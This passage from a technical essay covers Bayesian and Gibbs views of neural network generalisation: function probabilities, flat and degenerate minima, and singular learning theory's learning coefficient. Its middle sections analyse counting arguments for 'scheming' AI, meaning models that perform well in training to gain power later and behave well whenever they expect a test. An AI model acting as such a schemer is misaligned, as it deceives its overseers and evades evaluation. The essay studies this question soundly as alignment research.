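The expectation averages the Gibbs factor over the prior, restricted to weights that compute f. At b = 2 it is (5e^(−2) + 2e^(−8))/7 = 0.097 for label 0 and 1 for label 1. Multiplying by the prior probabilities 7/9 and 2/9 and normalizing gives 0.25 and 0.75, as in the table. Mingard and colleagues use the 0-or-1 likelihood when they compare Bayesian probabilities with networks trained on cross-entropy. Every network with the same labels then has the same factor, so the simple identity applies. They regard this likelihood as a low-temperature version of cross-entropy.

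For numerical outputs, one can use a tolerance instead. In replies to readers, Erdil does this for the same product network, f(x) = w₁w₂x, by rounding each slope to the nearest multiple of a small number. With uniform weights, the probability that the slope is within t of 0 is t(1 + log(1/t)). Elsewhere between −1 and 1, the slope s has density −log|s|/2, which gives the probabilities of the other rounded slopes.

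| Target slope | Probability within 0.01 | Probability within 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0.0010 |
| 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| 0.5 | 0.0069 | 0.000069 |
| 1 | 0.000025 | 0.0000000025 |

The odds of slope 0.25 against slope 0.5 are 2 to 1 at either tolerance, so they can be quoted without specifying one. Between the two tolerances, the odds of slope 0 against slope 0.5 rise from about 8 to 1 to about 15 to 1, and the odds of slope 0 against slope 1 rise from about 2,200 to 1 to about 400,000 to 1. In such cases, how much more likely f is than g depends on the tolerance chosen.

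The loss also varies slightly among functions that the tolerance treats as the same. For the example (1, 1), slopes within 0.01 of zero have losses between 0.98 and 1.02. The largest Gibbs factor among them is about 1.5 times the smallest at b = 10, but e⁴⁰ times the smallest at b = 1000. The simple identity is a good approximation only if b times the variation in loss is small, so a larger b requires a finer tolerance.

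One can also compare densities instead of probabilities. Qiu and colleagues note that densities over functions are generally ill-defined when the functions have infinitely many inputs. Evaluating the network at finitely many inputs avoids the problem. If different weights always give different outputs on these inputs, the density at the function computed by w is

p(f_w) = prior(w) / √det(JᵀJ)

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Where the outputs barely change with the weights, many weight settings map to a small part of function space, so the density there is high. If the slope is u³ and u is uniform, as in the earlier cube-root example, J at the input x = 1 is 3u². This is zero at u = 0, so the density is infinite there.

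Qiu and colleagues find that maximizing posterior density over functions leads to pathological solutions of this kind, with infinite density. In ReLU networks, the formula fails everywhere because a unit's weights can be rescaled without changing the outputs, which makes the determinant zero. Qiu and colleagues also show that choosing the evaluation inputs, and how much each one counts, amounts to choosing how to measure distance between functions. This choice can change which function has the highest density, but it doesn't affect the probability of a fixed set of functions.

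### Grouping weight settings by their loss

Some physicists group weight settings by loss alone, without asking which functions they compute. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, define the density of states Ω(E) as the number of weight settings with loss E. Its logarithm is the entropy S(E). With a uniform prior, the Gibbs probability of having loss E is proportional to

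Ω(E) exp(−bE) = exp(S(E) − bE)

For the nine-setting network and the example (1, 1), Ω is 2 at loss 0, 5 at loss 1 and 2 at loss 4. A low temperature favours small losses, but a larger loss can be more probable if far more settings produce it.

Mele and colleagues estimate Ω for networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, taking E to be the number of misclassified training examples. A network with 100 such weights has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, and checking one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it would hardly ever reach the rare settings with very few mistakes.

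They therefore use the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates Ω as it moves through weight space. At each step it proposes flipping some weights, and accepts a move from loss E to loss E′ with probability min(1, Ω(E)/Ω(E′)), using the current estimate of Ω. It then raises the estimate of S at the loss where it ends up, which makes further visits to that loss less likely. Once it has visited all losses about equally often, it halves the size of these increases and repeats. The counts must add up to the total number of weight settings, which fixes the scale of Ω.

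With this method, Mele and colleagues compared random data with images of handwritten digits and found that the structure of the inputs measurably affects the density of states. But part of the density's shape comes from symmetry. In a single-layer network with two classes, reversing the sign of every weight flips every prediction, so exactly as many weight settings get every answer wrong as get every answer right.

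Dividing Ω(0) by the total number of settings gives the chance that a single random draw fits the whole training set, but not how likely each fitting function is. In the nine-setting network with its example at (0, 0), Ω(0) is 9, which doesn't show that the settings split 5:2:2 among the slopes. To predict generalisation, one would also have to group the zero-loss settings by their error on new inputs.

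### Counting arguments

P(f) is hard to estimate, but counting functions is not a substitute, because some functions are much more likely than others. If a million functions fit the data and only ten of them generalise, those ten may still have most of the probability. In the nine-setting network with the example (0, 0), two of the three fitting functions have a nonzero slope, so a count gives nonzero slopes a probability of 2/3. Their actual probability is 4/9, and the flat line has the remaining 5/9.

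AI safety researchers have debated a counting argument about the goals of future AI systems. Joe Carlsmith examines it in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether training will produce "schemers". A schemer performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, in pursuit of a goal that extends beyond the training episode. Roughly, the episode is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training rewards a model for gold coins collected within ten minutes, a model whose goal is to get coins in those ten minutes could earn the same reward as one whose goal is to get coins for all time.

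According to this argument, a model needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward without scheming, such as getting gold coins during the episode or getting the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since performing well in training would serve any of these. In this sense, "more" schemers than non-schemers earn high reward. The conclusion is that, other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer.

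Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and is not convinced by its last step. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which so many goals could lead to scheming that it deserves substantial probability unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is unprincipled and informal.

#### Can one separate goals from the rest of a network?

The claim that schemers can have many different goals is easiest to understand if a network stores its goal separately, so that one could change the goal from making paperclips to making staples without changing anything else. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that training produces such networks. They argue that a separate goal is inefficient, because the network must keep information that would be useful for other goals but is useless for its own.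 On their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and people attribute a goal to it when doing so summarises its behaviour well.

One can treat a goal as the set of functions whose behaviour counts as pursuing it, and add up their prior probabilities. The identity does not require the goal to be stored separately, but someone still has to decide which behaviour counts, and on which inputs.

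#### What does "more" mean?

Carlsmith acknowledges that the space of possible goals is not well defined and may be infinite, in which case the argument needs a measure instead of a count. The 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. If an equilateral triangle is inscribed in a circle, the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one chooses the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints uniformly on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a radius and then a uniform point on it for the chord to cross at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint uniformly in the disc.

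Lists of goals have the same problem. We can count paperclips and staples as two goals or as one goal, office supplies. We can also divide "gold coins during the episode" into many goals that differ in how they treat damaged coins. These choices change the number of goals but not the total probability of a set of functions, because the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole. Untrained networks also have a well-defined probability distribution over functions, because practitioners draw the initial weights from a known distribution.

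#### Are the things being counted equally likely?

The strict argument is that SGD will probably select a schemer because there are more schemers than non-schemers among the possible models. This inference relies on the assumption that SGD is equally likely to select any of the models counted, which Carlsmith sees no good reason to believe. Similarly, someone who likes Mexican food best may eat at a Mexican restaurant even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one in the area.

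Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, meaning that they fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalised to other pairs. There are 100,000,000 pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the training examples. The fraction of these functions that get more than half of the other pairs right was too small for the software Belrose and Pope tried to compute, but working with logarithms puts it at roughly 10^(−185,000,000).

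Neural networks can express functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found such functions by adding a term to the loss that rewards errors on held-out data. On a two-class problem, the resulting networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, while ordinary training reached 98.5% on the test set.

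Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every outcome should get equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. They reject the principle entirely, along with the counting argument for scheming. Critics responded that the example refutes only a uniform distribution over functions. They argue that many more networks compute a simple function than a complicated one, so counting networks would not predict overfitting. The identity supports this reply, because guess and check with equally likely weight settings selects functions in proportion to the number of settings that compute them. Whether simple functions really have more settings is an empirical question.

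The addition example shows that counting functions gives wrong predictions, but this does not establish that scheming is improbable. Belrose and Pope would need the actual values of P(f) to support their estimate that its probability is 0.1% or less.

#### Counting weight settings instead

In a comment on Belrose and Pope, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. The phrase "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program contains only the shorter phrase and reads its goal from whatever bits come next, it can have any of a huge number of goals. Those free bits make the short specification probable, so its simplicity and the number of possible goals are the same advantage.

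The number of goals that would lead to scheming has to be weighed against the number of bits needed to fix the machinery that pursues them. Suppose, as a simple model, that all bit strings are equally likely as weights and that a network stores its goal in 100 bits. A schemer can have any content in these bits, while a non-schemer needs one particular content. If the rest of the network requires the same number of fixed bits in both cases, schemers are 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. Now suppose that scheming requires 150 additional fixed bits, for working out that good performance in training serves the goal and for acting on that conclusion. The odds become 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favour of non-schemers. If the non-schemer's behaviour takes only 20 bits to fix instead of 100, the odds in its favour rise to 2¹³⁰ to 1.

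Byrnes replies to one version of this objection that the discussion concerns powerful AI systems, which by assumption can already plan and deceive. If both kinds of model need this ability anyway, it doesn't favor either one, and the comparison depends only on what more a model needs to use the ability for scheming. Byrnes accepts that deception requires extra computation, because the system must keep track of both the truth and its cover story, but thinks this may matter very little.

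#### How much can training data change the odds?

Carlsmith offers a calculation against his own argument. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities. A hundred extra steps would then offset the larger number of schemer-like goals, and a large training run has far more steps than that.

For a Gibbs measure, the corresponding quantity is b times the difference in loss. Odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 are a log-odds of 69.3, so if non-schemers have lower average loss, a difference of 0.07 cancels these odds at b = 1000, and a difference of 0.00007 cancels them at b = 1,000,000. If the two kinds of model have the same loss, no value of b changes the odds. Carlsmith's hundred steps therefore help only if they favour non-schemers. The counting argument assumes that both kinds earn high reward, but the extra computation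 needed for scheming could still give schemers a slightly higher loss.

Additional data can also separate functions that were previously tied. Another participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) with a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. The trained agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes fixed this. Those episodes penalised going right, but astronomically many strategies besides seeking the coin would also have fitted them, and training did not produce any of those. This is evidence against equal probabilities for all fitting strategies, though the agents were far too simple to scheme.

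#### The missing ratios

The remaining disagreement is about the relative prior probability of different goals. A defender of the counting argument in the same discussion claims that, under any reasonable account of the neural network prior, unwanted generalisations with low loss and high prior probability vastly outnumber the wanted ones. His opponent asks why the same claim would not rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants, but neither has measured the prior.

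A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* proposes counting the possible weight settings of an enormous GPT-2-type network, stored in a fixed floating-point format. He expects that only a vanishingly small fraction of the settings that give a superintelligent system would give a friendly one. The post's author replies by analogy that hardly any of the possible genomes for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legged animals easily.

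The proposal specifies a prior, which a list of goals does not, but the fraction of friendly systems is a guess. Predicting the result of training also requires a different fraction. At low temperature, the Gibbs measure depends on the proportion of friendly systems among weight settings that fit the training data, which could be very different from their proportion among all capable systems.

Researchers have estimated P(f) for functions defined by their labels on a list of inputs. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for goals. That would require estimating the volume of the weight settings that fit a capable model's training data and sorting them by their behaviour on inputs where schemers and non-schemers act differently. Even choosing those inputs is hard, because a schemer behaves well whenever it expects a test.

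## Which minima dominate at low temperature and with much data

As b grows, the Gibbs measure concentrates near the lowest points of the loss. A network has many such points, and each one's share of the probability depends on the prior density there and on how quickly the loss rises around it, because weights with nearly the lowest loss have nearly the largest Gibbs factor.

### Laplace's approximation

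Take a network with a single weight, whose loss has a minimum at w* with second derivative h > 0. Close to w*, the loss is about L(w*) + h(w − w*)²/2, so the factor exp(−bL) is a Gaussian curve with standard deviation 1/√(bh). When b is large, this curve is so narrow that the prior density hardly changes across it. The area under the curve gives the mass of the minimum before division by Z:

mass ≈ prior(w*) exp(−b L(w*)) √(2π/(bh))

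With d weights, the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives) replaces h:

mass ≈ prior(w*) exp(−b L(w*)) (2π/b)^(d/2) / √det H

This is Laplace's approximation. The determinant is the product of the curvatures along d perpendicular directions, so a small determinant means a wide well. For two equally deep minima, the exponential and the power of b cancel, and each minimum's share is proportional to prior(w*)/√det H. Suppose the loss is w² around one minimum and 100w² around another, with w measured from each minimum, and the prior density is the same at both. The wider well then has ten times the probability, and lowering the temperature does not change this ratio. If one well is slightly deeper, the exponential factor gives it almost all the probability as the temperature falls.

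### Does rescaling the weights undermine this?

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if the loss rises quickly. The conjecture that flat minima generalise better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that most definitions of flatness can't support this conjecture.

One of their arguments uses the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying a layer's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α divides the second derivatives for the incoming weights by α² and multiplies those for the outgoing weights by α². Take the network f(x) = a ReLU(vx) again, with the loss (av − 1)² for positive v. Along the curve av = 1, the largest curvature is 2(a² + v²). This is 4 at a = v = 1 and about 200 at a = 0.1, v = 10, although the network computes the same function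 at both points. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalents with arbitrarily large maximum curvature. They also show that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers lies in a connected region of nearly constant loss with infinite volume, so this volume can't rank minima either.

Their other argument concerns changes of variable. Suppose the loss has two equally deep wells, at w = 1 and w = 8, each with curvature 2. If we store the weight as its cube root u, the wells move to u = 1 and u = 2, and their curvatures become 18 and 288. The wells have equal mass under a uniform prior on w, but under a uniform prior on u the well at u = 1 has four times the mass of the other, because √(288/18) = 4.

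As before, converting the prior along with the loss removes the disagreement. The converted density is proportional to u², so it is four times as high at u = 2 as at u = 1, which exactly offsets the difference in curvature. This cancellation occurs with any number of weights. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the old weights with respect to the new ones, the change of variable multiplies both the prior density and √det H by |det J|, so their ratio does not change.

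Rescaling within a fixed weight space is different, because it moves the network to another point without changing the prior. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the density at (1, 1) is about e⁴⁹ times the density at (0.1, 10). The function's probability includes contributions from the whole curve of weights that compute it, so it does not depend on where on the curve training stops. A proper prior gives any region a probability of at most 1, so infinite volumes are not a problem either.

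The objection therefore holds for flatness measured at a single weight setting, but not for Gibbs mass. Flatness is also not necessary for generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

### Wells that are flatter than a parabola

Laplace's approximation fails at degenerate minima, where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. The determinant is then zero, so the formula gives an infinite mass. Every point on the curve av = 1 is degenerate, because the loss does not change along the curve. An isolated minimum can also be degenerate, such as that of w⁴ at w = 0, where the second derivative is zero. The actual mass of a degenerate minimum is finite and still doesn't depend on the coordinates, but one can't calculate it from the Hessian.

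A common workaround is to add a small number to the zero eigenvalues. The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* criticises this practice. The result depends on the arbitrary choice of number, as the quartic well shows. At b = 10,000, the integral of exp(−bw⁴) is 0.18, but Laplace's formula gives 0.25 if one adds 0.01 to the second derivative and 2.5 if one adds 0.0001.

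The exact integrals for the two kinds of well are easy to compare:

∫ exp(−bw²) dw = 1.77 b^(−1/2)

∫ exp(−bw⁴) dw = 1.81 b^(−1/4)

Suppose a loss has one well of each kind, far enough apart not to overlap, with equal depth and equal prior density. The quartic well has 1.02 b^(1/4) times the mass of the quadratic one. Unlike the ratio between two quadratic wells, this ratio keeps growing as the temperature falls. The last column of the table shows the effect of raising the bottom of the quartic well by 0.001, which multiplies its mass by exp(−0.001b).

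| b | Mass of quartic well ÷ mass of quadratic well, equal depth | Same ratio, quartic well raised by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 1,911 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 8.6 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 0.00046 |

The raised well has more probability mass until b reaches about 1,900, even though its minimum loss is higher. In Bayesian inference, b is the number of training examples, so the more probable solution changes as data accumulate.

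### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician, developed singular learning theory to handle degenerate minima in general. The theory replaces the Hessian with a measurement of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. (The loss here is the expected loss on new data from the same source, which the training loss approaches as n grows.) As ε goes to zero, the volume shrinks like

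V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. For the loss w², the weights with loss below ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A nondegenerate minimum in d dimensions has λ = d/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ in terms of bits in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. When ε is already small and m = 1, specifying the region of nearly optimal weights twice as precisely takes about λ more bits. For a nondegenerate minimum with a million weights, this is about 500,000 bits.

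The learning coefficient also determines how the Gibbs mass depends on temperature. If V(ε) = cε^λ and the minimum loss is zero, integrating exp(−bε) over the volume gives

Z = c Γ(λ + 1) b^(−λ)

where Γ is the gamma function. The free energy, −log Z, therefore grows like λ log b.

In the two-unit ReLU network from the first section, the ramp and ReLU(x) have different coefficients because they leave different numbers of weights free. Around a typical weight setting for the ramp, four independent directions change the function, so λ = 2 (given enough inputs for the changes to show). For ReLU(x) with the spare unit's outgoing weight at zero, only three directions change the function, so λ = 1.5. If the spare unit is off for every possible input, its outgoing weight is free too, so λ = 1.

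For more complicated losses, the calculation uses resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry. The theorem provides a change of variables after which, in each of several patches, the loss is a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ and the prior density, converted to the new variables, behaves like |u₁|^(h₁) |u₂|^(h₂) ⋯. The coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) in any patch, and m is the largest number of variables that attain this value in the same patch. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives the example of a network with three weights whose loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ above its minimum. For this network λ = 3/4, half the value of 3/2 for a nondegenerate minimum.

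This calculation also resolves the problem of coordinates, because λ stays the same when the density is converted along with the loss. If u is the cube root of w, the loss w² becomes u⁶. A uniform density over u would give λ = 1/6, but converting the uniform density over w gives a density proportional to u², so λ = (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2, as before.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

With b = n and L the average negative log-likelihood, Watanabe's theorem gives the free energy of the whole weight space for large n:

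F = n L(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R

Here w₀ is a weight setting that minimises the expected loss on new data, and L(w₀) is its loss on the training examples. The remainder R is random but doesn't grow with n. The free energy of a region with its own best solution has a similar formula, which uses that solution's loss and the region's coefficient. Since the Gibbs probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F), a region whose free energy is 10 lower than another's is about 22,000 times as probable.

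The first term penalises poor fit and grows in proportion to n. The second penalises complexity, meaning the rarity of nearly optimal weights, and grows much more slowly. As n increases, the region with the better fit therefore eventually dominates. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ gains an ever larger share of the probability.

For nondegenerate (regular) models, λ is d/2 and m is 1, and the first two terms are essentially the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. A rough calculation shows how badly this criterion suits large networks. The smallest network in the table from Zhang and colleagues has 1,209,866 weights. With n = 50,000 and λ = d/2, its complexity term would be about 6.5 million. A network that gives each of ten classes probability 0.1 has a total loss of only 115,000 on the same data, so guessing would have far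 more Gibbs mass than fitting. For fitting to win, its coefficient could exceed that of guessing by at most about 10,600, which is less than 1% of the number of weights. (Since n is smaller than the number of weights here, the large-n formula is only a guide.)

The theorem requires several conditions:

- *Data and weights.* The examples are independent draws from one source, and the weights lie in a closed, bounded region with an optimal setting in its interior. The prior must also be well behaved.
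- *Smoothness.* The log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, which means that a convergent power series describes it near each point.
- *One optimal prediction.* All optimal weights give the same probability distribution for the data.
- *Controlled fluctuations.* Let g be the log-likelihood of an example under the optimal weights minus its log-likelihood under w. Near the optimum, the average of g must be at least a constant times the average of g². This holds if the network can represent the data source exactly or if the model is regular, but it can fail otherwise.

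ReLU networks have corners, so they violate the smoothness condition. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* dismisses this as probably unimportant. Erdil is more worried about it in the discussion of *my impression of singular learning theory*. He thinks that treating a network as analytic is a much riskier simplification than treating it as smooth, because the values of an analytic function in a small region determine it everywhere.

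The coefficient of log n in the free energy also depends on how one approximates the Gibbs measure. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes that, for degenerate models, replacing the measure with a product of independent distributions changes this coefficient.

### Two valleys that cross

The product network f(x) = w₁w₂x, trained to output 0 at x = 1, has the loss L = w₁²w₂². The loss is zero on both axes of weight space. The axes cross at the origin, which makes it a singular point, meaning a point where the set of minima crosses itself or has a cusp. All the zero-loss settings compute the same function, f(x) = 0, so the example isolates the effect of the crossing.

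Let both weights be uniform between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε when the slope w₁w₂ is within √ε of 0. Multiplying the earlier formula for this probability by 4, the area of the square, gives

V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

The learning coefficient at the origin is therefore 1/2, and the multiplicity is 2. At (0, 1), where the loss is close to w₁², the coefficient is also 1/2 but the multiplicity is 1, so the origin has only a logarithmic advantage.

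This advantage develops slowly. The next table gives the share of the low-loss area inside a central box where both weights are between −0.1 and 0.1. The box covers 1% of the square.

| ε | Area with loss below ε | Share in the central box |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.224 | 18% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00408 | 55% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0000593 | 69% |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 84% |

ε would have to be about 10⁻³⁹⁹ to bring the share up to 99%, because the strip of low-loss weights along each axis has a width proportional to 1/r at distance r from the origin, so every tenfold range of distances contains the same area. At ε = 10⁻¹², the ranges from 0.001 to 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1 each contain 31% of the area, and the small square inside 0.001 contains 7%.

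In the discussion of his essay, Erdil estimates the effect of the crossing. He rounds the slope to the nearest multiple of η, as before, and restricts the weights to a grid with spacing s. Every point in a disc of radius √η around the origin then rounds to the flat line. He counts about η/s² grid points in the disc and about √η/s elsewhere along the axes, and concludes that the origin accounts for almost all of them as η/s² goes to zero.

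The areas contradict this estimate. With η = 2 × 10⁻⁶, a slope rounds to zero if |w₁w₂| < 10⁻⁶, which is the condition for ε = 10⁻¹² in the table. The disc has only 11% of the area, and its share falls as η shrinks. Erdil's contributions along the axes add up to a total proportional to (η/s²) log(1/η), which is larger than his figure for the disc when η is small. He also uses the wrong limit. If η is much smaller than s², the only grid points that round to zero are those exactly on the axes, and about 10% of them are in the central box. The origin dominates only if the grid is fine compared with η and "near the origin" means a neighbourhood of fixed size.

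### Do singular points matter if the function is the same?

Erdil doubts that singular points help to explain generalisation. He asks why anyone would need to know which point on the two axes is most likely if they all compute the flat line. His formula for the probability of a function already accounts for how many weight settings compute it. He accepts that the continuous theory is better for studying how singular points contribute to the partition function, but he doesn't see what new predictions about networks follow from it.

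One of his critics replies that training stops after finitely many steps, so the network ends near a minimum rather than on it. Moving w₁ by 0.01 from (0, 1) changes the slope from 0 to 0.01, while moving both weights by 0.01 from the origin changes it only to 0.0001. A network that stops near the origin is therefore likely to compute a function closer to the optimal one than a network that stops near (0, 1).

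The same critic suggests looking for cases in which the minima compute different functions. One such case is a network with a second input z, f(x, z) = w₁w₂x + w₁z, trained only on examples with x = 1, z = 0 and y = 0. The training loss is still w₁²w₂², but when w₂ = 0 the network computes w₁z, which can differ from zero on new inputs with nonzero z. The probability that |w₁| exceeds 0.1 is 45% for a point picked uniformly along the two zero-loss lines, but 16% among weights with loss below 10⁻¹². The crossing of the lines therefore makes predictions near zero more likely on inputs that the training data did not cover.

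This example is consistent with Erdil's formula, because prior probabilities defined with a small tolerance already include the extra volume near the crossing. The learning coefficient and multiplicity describe how this volume changes with the tolerance, which a count at one fixed resolution does not show. The example still meets Watanabe's condition that there is one optimal prediction, because that condition concerns only data from the training source.

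Another participant in the discussion agrees that the clustering of volume around singular points is what the theory adds to earlier ideas about broad minima. He doubts that it applies to real networks, because he sees no mechanism that would attract SGD to such points. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* is much more optimistic about the theory, but it also names the relation between SGD and Bayesian inference as its biggest source of doubt.

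### Estimating the coefficient in trained networks

Nobody can resolve the singularities of a large network by hand, but one can estimate λ near a trained weight setting w* by sampling. If the low-loss volume around w* is proportional to ε^λ, weights drawn from the Gibbs measure near w* have an average excess loss of λ/b. Multiplying the measured excess by b recovers the coefficient. Lau and colleagues define their estimator in this way:

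λ̂ = b × (average of L(w) over sampled weights − L(w*)), with b = n/log n

The choice of b comes from Watanabe, who showed that the average total loss at this temperature agrees with the free energy in its leading terms. For n = 50,000, b is about 4,620, so an average excess loss of 0.1 gives an estimate of 462.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples using Langevin dynamics, starting at w* and using random batches of data. Each step combines a move down the gradient, a pull back towards w* and Gaussian noise. Without the pull, the sampler could move into another well. A step takes about as much computation as a step of SGD.

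The exact coefficients are known for deep linear networks, whose layers have no activation function. The estimates closely matched these values in networks with up to 100 million weights, even when SGD had supplied the starting point. The estimator has not been checked this way on ordinary networks, because their true coefficients are unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar models.

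They made such comparisons for ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum (the extent to which each SGD step continues the previous ones) one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated coefficient and higher test accuracy, although most of the networks reached zero training loss. This is a correlation in one architecture and one data set, so the training settings might have improved accuracy in some way other than by lowering the coefficient.

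The coefficient also depends on the size of the ball chosen around w*. A ball's coefficient is the smallest among its points, and a larger ball may contain a more degenerate minimum. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that increasing the radius can therefore lower the coefficient but never raise it. Sampling is also slow, because the Langevin process can need many passes through the data to settle. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes measuring local volume directly, which requires few samples and also works far from a minimum. This gives the volume at a chosen tolerance instead of an exponent.

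Researchers have also used the estimated coefficient to track the training of transformers, the architecture of current language models. According to Lau and colleagues, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used it to identify distinct stages as small language models acquired in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the text. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later more complex structures such as matching nested parentheses.

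Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. A transformer could learn a general method or memorise the problems in its training set. During training, the transformers first approached the general method, then moved towards memorisation, which had a higher estimated coefficient. This resembles the change from the quartic to the quadratic well as b increases, except that it happened with more training steps rather than more data.

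### When a simpler but worse solution wins

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the free energy formula to AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what people want. Suppose that one region U of weight space contains a simple solution that is slightly wrong, and another region V contains a complex solution that does exactly what the developers intended. Let δ > 0 be the extra loss of the simple solution and Δ > 0 the amount by which its learning coefficient is lower. Leaving out the smaller terms, the log-odds in favour of U are

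Δ log n − δn

The simple solution is therefore more probable as long as n/log n < Δ/δ. For the quadratic and quartic wells, Δ is 1/4 and δ is 0.001, so the formula predicts a change at n ≈ 1,890, close to the exact value of 1,911. If Δ were 50 instead, the simple solution would remain more probable until n was about 671,000.

The Gibbs measure could thus put most of its probability on an unintended behaviour even if the training data specify the intended one perfectly, meaning that no other behaviour has a lower expected loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this may matter for alignment because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A simple rule that matches these values on most training inputs could have a much lower coefficient than an accurate representation of them. Pruning and reduced numerical precision, which developers use to make models cheaper to run,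 also give up some accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

This outcome is mathematically possible, but whether it occurs depends on Δ and δ, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not estimate for aligned and misaligned behaviour. The intended behaviour may be the simpler one. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the solution that generalised had the lower coefficient, and further training led away from it. The argument also assumes that SGD follows the Bayesian preference as training proceeds, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

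Even in Bayesian inference, the more probable region does not always give better predictions. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) points out that complexity adds λ log n to the free energy but only λ to the expected loss on new data multiplied by n. In the two-well example, predictions averaged over the simpler, quartic well would be better only while 0.001n is less than 1/4, or up to n = 250. Between 250 and about 1,900 examples, the quartic well would have more of the probability but give worse predictions.

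## Whether functions that occupy more weight space are simpler

Erdil's complexity c(f) is low for every probable function, because he defines it as −log P(f). The claim that networks favour simple functions says more than this. It says that the probable functions are also simple by a standard that does not mention the network. The usual argument runs in both directions:

- *Simple functions are probable.* As in Erdil's example of stored bits, a function that needs few bits leaves the rest free.
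- *Probable functions are simple.* A function that many settings compute takes few bits to specify, given the architecture and the prior.

A further premise is that the functions worth learning are simple, and that the prior therefore favours them. The claim that probable functions are simple is close to a theorem. The converse, that simple functions are probable, depends on the architecture and is sometimes false.

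### From high probability to a short description

Suppose P(f) = 1/1000. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1,000 functions can be at least as probable as f. If we list all functions from most to least probable, we can identify f by its position in the list, which takes about 10 bits. In general, about log₂(1/P(f)) bits are enough for any network.

This description only helps someone who can reconstruct the list, which depends on the network. Kolmogorov complexity removes that dependence. K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f on a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The program outputs f as a string, such as the 128 output labels of a function of seven binary inputs. The first billion digits of π have low complexity because a short program computes them, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Mingard (2025), in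 *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, notes that switching to another universal computer changes K(f) by at most a constant that does not depend on f, because each computer can simulate the other.

One way for a program to output f is to reconstruct the list and look up the right position. It needs a description of the architecture and the prior, whose length we can call c, and then the position of f. So K(f) is at most about log₂(1/P(f)) + c, which rearranges to

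P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

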